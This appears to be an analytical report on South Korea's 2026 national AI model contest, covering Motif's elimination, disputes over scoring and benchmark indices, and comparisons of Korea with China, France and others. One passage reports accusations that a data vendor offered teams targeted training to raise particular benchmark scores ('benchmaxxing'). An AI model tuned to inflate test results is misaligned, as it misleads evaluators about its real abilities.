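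Giving the best team all 25 points would have kept Motif in, but the winner would then get full marks even if all four models were poor. The ministry said it had worked out the criteria with the teams, and that none objected when it sent them the final version. Motif had a weaker case for complaining about the formula after the result than before it.

The agency running the contest dismissed the objection on 10 September. *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각* (김, 2026) reports that the agency's notice gave no reasons and that the ministry promised to explain the decision to Motif separately.

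### Did users mark the model or the name?

The users knew which company had made each model. Motif suspected that this had lowered its score, because LG and SK Telecom are household names in Korea. The ministry had kept the names visible since the first stage, reasoning that users can often identify a model by asking it a few questions.

The scores are weak evidence of such a bias. Upstage is also a start-up, and its user score was within a point of LG's. Motif got 56 per cent of the available points from the start-up heads and 57 per cent from the public, while the other three teams averaged 75 per cent from each group. If Motif's low scores were mainly due to its lack of fame, the start-up heads, who presumably knew the company better, should have marked it down less than the public did.

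But even a small bias could have changed the result. Motif would have stayed in the contest with 3.3 more points from users, which would have given it 17.4 out of 25, still the lowest user score of the four.

The users may also have been judging the interface and outside tools rather than the model. Park Seung-hee, a vice president at the software company Nara Knowledge Information, notes in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, that usability depends on these as well. A company with fewer than 30 people is likely to be at a disadvantage in both areas. This seems at least as plausible an explanation as the company's name, but outsiders can't tell without a record of what the users did.

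The experts' marks are even harder to check. Kan and colleagues think criteria such as development strategy and impact on the ecosystem favour large companies. They also heard that some reviewers worried that foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad. That objection would be odd, because the contest requires teams to publish their technology. Even Lee Seung-hyun concedes that ten people's written opinions are a weak basis for 35 points.

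### Was Motif's 47 trained for the test?

Motif's rivals also complained, about AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data. AfterQuery had announced on LinkedIn that it had been Motif 3's "only data partner". Around July, it had approached teams in the contest and offered to raise their scores on particular benchmarks, a practice known as benchmaxxing, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*.

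Motif replied that the collaboration was meant to make the model a better agent, not only to raise its benchmark scores. *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수* (장, 김 and 이, 2026) reports that an employee of a rival company suggested Motif could settle the matter by publishing its scores from before and after the work with AfterQuery.

The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate the accusation. The company found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting, where a model does well on the test questions but not on similar new ones. The ministry therefore didn't count the accusation against Motif. This finding doesn't rule out intensive training on tasks that closely resemble the tests, because Artificial Analysis sees a model's answers but not its training data.

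Motif's result on the state agency's confidential benchmark helps its case a little. It scored only 0.1 points less than LG and 0.7 less than SK Telecom, so its performance did not collapse on questions it couldn't have been trained on. But all four models scored between 84 and 90 per cent, so the test may have been too easy to show much difference between them.

### LG's bet on size

According to 박, LG AI Research co-head Lim Woo-hyung defended enlarging the model first as a strategic choice that LG had to make sooner or later. LG said it had also concentrated on learning to train and run such a large model reliably, which an index score doesn't directly measure.

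This argument suited the contest better than the index. The experts could award 20 of their 35 points for strategy, technology, results and plans, and LG received their highest score. But it led the other two surviving teams by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, so the experts hardly treated the size of LG's model as a decisive advantage.

The government was moving in the same direction. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, had said that a model on the level of Anthropic's Mythos would take about 10,000 of the newest chips, costing some 3.5 trillion won. Kim (2026), in *Top AAII Motif Eliminated*, reads the result as a sign that the government cared less about which model was currently best than about which companies could keep up with the leading foreign companies. Kim may be right, but Motif had just come closer to them than LG had, with a much smaller model.

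### The index changes in September

On 4 September, 17 days after the result, Artificial Analysis replaced the version of the index that the ministry had used. The new version relied more on private tests, so the dispute over Motif may have prompted the change.

George Cameron, the company's co-founder, denied this, telling 장 that the overhaul was not a response to any particular event and that the company applies the same method to every model. He was in Seoul for an event held by LG, one of the teams in the contest, but nothing suggests that this affected the index. His account is plausible because seventeen days would have been very little time to prepare and check a new test like AA-Briefcase, with its long business projects.

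The change still shows a problem with using the index in a public contest. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A day later it ranked second in the world only because the tests had changed. A ministry that announces its scoring months in advance can't know which abilities the index will measure when teams submit their models, unless it also specifies which version it will use.

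### The third stage

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models. The ministry plans to finish judging the models in mid-February and keep two, according to 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*. Each team gets about 1,000 B200 chips for this stage, up from 768 in the first half of 2026.

By early November the ministry had not settled the scoring. It was discussing a blind user test, with company and model names hidden, and one person in the industry said it was leaning towards using one. The weights may change too. One of the remaining teams wants benchmarks to count for less because even a fairly small model can raise its score by concentrating on particular tests. Lee Seung-hyun would limit outside indices to 20 to 30 per cent, or use them only as a pass mark, and would measure usability by factors such as response time and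 running costs.

Kim Kyung-man, a senior official at the ministry, expects the criteria to be a "moving target" that follows the technology (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*). That would keep the tests relevant, but it could easily lead to another dispute like Naver's if the ministry settles the details late.

A much larger programme may supersede the contest. The government has proposed spending 4.7 trillion won, about 39 times the cost of the chips for the contest's third stage, on developing models comparable to the world's best. It has not yet decided how the programme will relate to the contest.

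Based on the August scores, LG would be the next team eliminated. It was 0.9 points behind Upstage, and under the August rule it could have closed that gap by scoring four more points on the index.

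## Does the ranking make Korea third in AI?

In January 2026, South Korea had a good claim to third place in AI, behind the United States and China, and in August its claim was stronger. The claim had weakened by December because a model from the French company Mistral scored well above every Korean model that Artificial Analysis had tested on the current version of its index. Korea's best models stayed far behind China's all year.

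### Several good companies

In early 2026, Artificial Analysis first called Korea the clear third in AI. Its leading evidence was K-EXAONE's score of 32. K-EXAONE was the only model in LG's top ten from outside China and the United States.

The company repeated the claim on 26 August with stronger evidence. Kim (2026), in *AAII*, reports that four Korean companies had a model scoring above 30 by then. Motif 3, at 47, and Upstage's new Solar Pro 4, at 42, were the highest-scoring models from outside the United States and China.

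None of the four came near the top score of 63, which went to an American model. Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* explains that third place reflected the number of Korean companies with competitive models. Artificial Analysis mentioned two more developers, the telecommunications company KT and the start-up Trillion Labs. It credited Korea's talent, public investment and the incentives of the national model project.

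How much credit the project deserves is debatable. The ministry had eliminated Motif eight days earlier, and Upstage had entered the weaker Solar Open 2 in the contest instead of Solar Pro 4, which it kept closed, as Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 4* confirms. But Motif had only 768 B200 chips, the same number that the state gave each team, so it might not have built its model without the contest.

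Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, went further than Artificial Analysis and said that Korea had overtaken the United States to rank second in open-weight models. He was right if countries are compared by their best model. Motif 3 was five points ahead of Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, and Kan and colleagues called Motif 3 the best open model from outside China. The lead lasted until the autumn, when Thinking Machines and Amazon both released stronger open-weight models.

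### France and the other candidates

Korea and France have taken turns in third place, if we go by each country's best model.

| Time in 2026 | Index version | Best known Korean score | Best known French score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4.0 | K-EXAONE, 32 | Mistral Small 4 and Magistral Medium 1.2, 27 |
| End of April | 4.0 | K-EXAONE, 32 | Mistral Medium 3.5, 39 |
| August | 4.1.1 | Motif 3, 47 | below 42 |
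| November | 5 | Solar Pro 4, 14 | Mistral Large 4, 26 |

The March scores come from an Artificial Analysis post that OKX republished. LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5* dates the next French model to 29 April and gives its score as 39, seven points above K-EXAONE's.

A month later, on 30 May, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Kim, announced that an unfinished Solar model had scored above 40. According to AI Scroll's *South Korea Breaks Into US-China AI Top Tier*, he wrote that only American and Chinese laboratories had done so before. That was apparently true, but the French company Mistral had fallen just one point short, so France probably had a better model than Korea for most of May.

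The same measure also supports the August claim. Mistral's best model at the time was still Medium 3.5. On version 5 of the index, it scores 5 and Solar Pro 4 scores 14.

Mistral Large 4 changed the order in October. Mistral describes it as open-weight, unlike Solar Pro 4. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives it a score of 26, while Artificial Analysis' *Upstage* still listed Solar Pro 4 at 14 in late November.

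Motif 3 might have done better than Solar Pro 4, but it has no score on version 5. Opper's *Motif 3*, a page from a company that gives developers access to many models, has only a score of 33.6 on an earlier version. Three models with scores on both version 4.1.1 and version 5 suggest roughly where Motif 3 would be. LG AI Research's K-EXAONE 2.0 fell from 31 to 7.6, Solar Pro 4 fell from 42 to 14, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B fell from 52 to 20. These pairs lie almost on a straight line, and Motif 3's 47 is halfway between the last two:

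**14 + (47 − 42) × (20 − 14) ÷ (52 − 42) = 17**

A score of 17 would leave Motif 3 nine points behind Mistral Large 4 and about level with K2 Horizon, a model from the United Arab Emirates that scored 18. LG's newer K-EXAONE 2.5 could put Korea back in front if its results on LG's own tests carried over to the whole index, but Artificial Analysis has not published a score for it.

The Emirates have improved quickly too. On version 4.1.1, their earlier K2-V2 scored 14 and the original K-EXAONE scored 22, according to Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE vs K2-V2*.

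Canada's main developer, Cohere, concentrates on models that companies can run privately with their own data. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) adds that a deal with the German company Aleph Alpha has strengthened Cohere's position in Europe. Companies that run models this way may prefer one that declines to answer instead of guessing to one that scores a few points higher on the index. Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026) reports that Cohere's Command A+ had a hallucination rate of 14 per cent on AA-Omniscience, the factual test, compared with 24 per cent for Solar Pro 4.

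Britain is hard to place because its leading laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Britain is far ahead of Korea if DeepMind's models count as British. Otherwise, it has no comparable developer of its own on these lists.

Korea still has more developers than France. Four Korean companies scored above 30 in August, while France's standing depends almost entirely on Mistral. This matters much more to a country that wants its industry to survive one company's failure than to a customer, who needs only one good model.

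### Counting models, months and users

Stanford University's AI Index, which counts "notable" models, also puts Korea third. The United States had 50 from 2025, China had 30 and Korea had five. The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026) reports that the ministry publicised this result in April 2026, along with Korea's first place in AI patents per person.

The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* reports that Stanford then agreed to raise the Korean count to eight after the ministry asked for another check. Korea was already third with five, so the revision didn't change its rank. Korea's count has also grown across editions. The edition published in 2024 had no Korean models, and the next had one, from LG.

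But a model can be notable without being competitive. The eight notable models include the first-round entry from NC AI, which finished last in the government's contest, and an LG model that analyses tissue images. Half come from LG.

Stanford's count also overlaps with evidence LG had already cited. The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI* notes that Stanford draws on Epoch AI's list of notable models. Being on both lists is therefore closer to one endorsement than two.

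Microsoft tried to measure quality instead, estimating in November 2025 how many months each country's best model trailed OpenAI's GPT-5. Only seven countries had a model among the top 200, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. The table combines the estimates in THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) with the usage figures in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

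| Country | Months behind the leading model | Share of people using AI, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 28.3% |
| China | 5.3 | not compared here |
| South Korea | 5.9 | 30.7% |
| France | 7.0 | 44.0% |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 | 38.9% |
| Canada | 7.8 | 35.0% |
| Israel | 11.6 | 36.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | not among the seven | 64.0% |

By this estimate, Korea was third, 0.6 months (about 18 days) behind China. Such a small gap is hard to reconcile with the ranking two months later, when K-EXAONE scored ten points below the leading Chinese models.

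The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. KMJournal reports that Microsoft combined scores for coding, knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and information retrieval. It doesn't mention the long agentic tasks on which K-EXAONE lost many points. Microsoft also compared older models, EXAONE 4.0 for Korea and DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus for China, and both countries had better ones by January.

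Microsoft's entry for Britain was Gemma 3, a Google model. It's odd to credit Britain with Gemma but not with Gemini, Google's much stronger closed model.

The usage column measures AI use rather than the ability to build models. The United States builds the best models but had the lowest usage figure in the table. Korea's usage rose to 37.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, which Digital Today calls the steepest growth in the world, but this moved it only from eighteenth place to sixteenth. In the same quarter, usage reached 47.8 per cent in France and 70.1 per cent in the Emirates.

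Much of Korea's growth in AI use also went to foreign products. Korea is the second-largest market for paid ChatGPT subscriptions, according to The Decoder, so high usage is weak evidence that Korean models are strong.

Korea is roughly third among countries in infrastructure, far behind the first two. KMJournal puts Korea's data centre capacity at 6.9 gigawatts, level with Japan's. China has 31.9 gigawatts, about five times as much, and the United States has 53.7. Microsoft ranked Korea and Japan fourth because it counted the European Union, with 11.9 gigawatts, as one competitor.

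### Did Korea get closer to China?

Korea's best open-weight model was 10 points behind China's in January and 13 behind in August. The table's January scores come from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* and LG, and its August scores come from Artificial Analysis and Kim.

| | January, version 4.0 | August, version 4.1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese open-weight score | 42 (GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2) | 60 (Kimi K3) |
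| Best Korean open-weight score | 32 (K-EXAONE) | 47 (Motif 3) |
| Gap | 10 | 13 |
| Korean score as a share of the Chinese one | 76% | 78% |
| Gap for LG's best model | 10 | 29 |

The two gaps come from different scales, so the extra three points could in principle be an effect of the new tests. Two models with scores on both versions help to check this. K-EXAONE fell from 32 to 22 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro from 54 to 43. A model with 42 on the old scale should therefore score about 31.5 on the new one:

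**22 + (42 − 32) × (43 − 22) ÷ (54 − 32) ≈ 31.5**

The January gap would have been about 9.5 points on the August scale, so it does seem to have widened. This calculation relies on Artificial Analysis's own estimate for K-EXAONE, which would have to be several points too high to reverse the result.

Korea did improve quickly. On the August scale, its best open-weight score rose from 22 to 47 in about seven months. The scores of Upstage's closed models rose even faster, from 14 for Solar Pro 3 to 42 for Solar Pro 4, which came out in August. Most of Upstage's gain came from agentic work and long documents, while its accuracy on factual questions stayed at 19 per cent.

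China's top score rose slightly more over the same period, from about 31.5 to 60, and most of the final jump came from Kimi K3. The next-best Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 53 in mid-August, only six points more than Motif 3.

Korea compares less well with another Chinese model, Alibaba's small Qwen 3.8 27B, which beat Motif 3 by five points with less than a tenth of its total parameters. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called the Alibaba model "truly astonishing".

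Korea may have come a little closer to China if the gap is measured in time instead of points. MiniMax M3, which scores 45 on version 4.1.1, shared the lead among open-weight models on 16 June. Motif 3 passed that score in July, so it was at most about six weeks behind the Chinese leaders. In January the delay was nearer two months, because Moonshot had released a model better than K-EXAONE by 6 November. The gap in points still grew, because China's best score rose so much in the weeks between MiniMax M3 and Motif 3.

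The newest scores look worse for Korea. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 on version 5.0.1, compared with roughly 17 for Motif 3. The Chinese model is recent and the Korean one dates from the summer, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap between the two countries' laboratories, but it fairly reflects what someone could download in November.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the top American and Chinese models as almost level. If so, the large gap in the ranking of countries is between second and third.

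### Who uses the Korean models?

Few people outside Korea seem to use Korean AI models. Axios describes HyperCLOVA X, which Naver designed for the Korean market, as important mainly in Korea. Opper offers developers more than 700 models, but neither Motif 3 nor K-EXAONE 2.0 is among them.

Upstage has the best evidence of interest abroad. It reported that developers on global platforms had processed 80 billion tokens with Solar Pro 4 in three days, in a statement that Webull carried. The number sounds enormous, but tokens are cheap. At Solar Pro 4's average list price of 22 cents per million tokens, the bill would be:

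**80,000 million tokens × $0.22 per million ≈ $17,600**

The average assumes a typical mix of new text, repeated text and answers, so the true figure could be a few times higher or lower. Either way, it is little business for a model meant to compete worldwide. Sung Kim argues that companies need AI that works in practice and doesn't just score well on tests. That is a reasonable response to a mediocre index score, but it makes evidence of lasting use more important.

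Money is another weakness. Kan and colleagues report that Motif had raised only $17 million, while Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first funding round. The state's chips partly made up for the lack of private investment, so Motif was left vulnerable when the ministry dropped it. Kan and colleagues think the company may have to leave Korea to find capital and computing power. Korea would then lose the model that did most to support its claim in August.

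The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that the government had made teams compete because it had so few chips, and that it could not go on like this. Korean models had 300 to 750 billion parameters, while the largest foreign ones had several trillion.

### A government that wants to be third

The Korean government officially aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, so it has an interest in the headline. Bae ran LG AI Research before he became minister, and EXAONE 4.0 was his last major project there. When Microsoft published its estimate in November 2025, he wrote that Korea was "no longer falling behind in the global AI race".

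The government's interest is more likely to affect which results the public hears about than to make the scores wrong. Third place in notable models makes a better announcement than sixteenth place in usage or a 13-point gap to China. Artificial Analysis and Microsoft produced the scores, and the ministry's own contest eliminated the company with the best one.

Some officials were more careful than the headline writers. In Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon on South Korea's 'Top 3' AI Status*, Bae calls third place far from satisfying and says he wants models that industry and citizens use widely. He also says the project aims for a group of competing companies instead of one national champion, which fits the August claim well. Lim Moon-young, a member of parliament for the governing party, praised the result but cautioned that the index "isn't the whole story".

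### A model nobody can withdraw

Korea can benefit from having its own model even if it isn't the world's third best. In 2026 the American government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and delayed two OpenAI models. A Korean hospital or ministry that relied on Fable 5 would have had no say in the ban. Kan and colleagues conclude that a country can fully protect itself only by training its own models and running them on its own chips.

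A downloaded foreign model offers much of the same protection until it becomes outdated, though its licence may limit what Korean companies can do with it. Moonshot already requires companies that earn more than $20 million a year from selling access to models to negotiate a separate agreement for Kimi K3. The lasting advantage of a national model is that Korea keeps people who can train the next one, and for that purpose, having several companies with this ability matters more than one high score.

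The argument is weaker for hardware. Korean laboratories train on American chips from Nvidia, which are subject to US export controls. Korea has its own AI chip designers, and LG has adopted a FuriosaAI chip to run its EXAONE models. But Kan and colleagues place FuriosaAI and Rebellions, another Korean designer, well behind Nvidia in software and scale. A national model therefore replaces dependence on a foreign laboratory with dependence on a foreign chip company. A cutoff in chip supply would take longer to have an effect, because chips already in Korean data centres would keep working.

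Korea also has bargaining power because SK Hynix and Samsung make the fast memory that Nvidia needs for its processors. No other country competing for third place can match this. *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that countries with advanced manufacturing will become important links between an American and a Chinese technological bloc. This is perhaps the best case for Korea's importance in AI, and it has little to do with K-EXAONE's score.

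Kan and colleagues believe that Nvidia has probably secured favourable memory prices from SK Hynix while helping the wider SK Group build data centres. This could benefit Korea's AI programme at the expense of SK Hynix's shareholders.

Computing power should become less scarce if current plans succeed. In July 2026 Korea announced $919 billion of investment to build 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. The first phase would more than double today's capacity. Much of the new capacity will probably serve Anthropic or OpenAI, but Korea could give some of it to its own laboratories if access to foreign AI became unreliable.

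However, Kan and colleagues point out that every major state could afford what Motif 3 cost to train. If that budget was enough for one small team to take Korea to third place, a small team in another country could overtake it.
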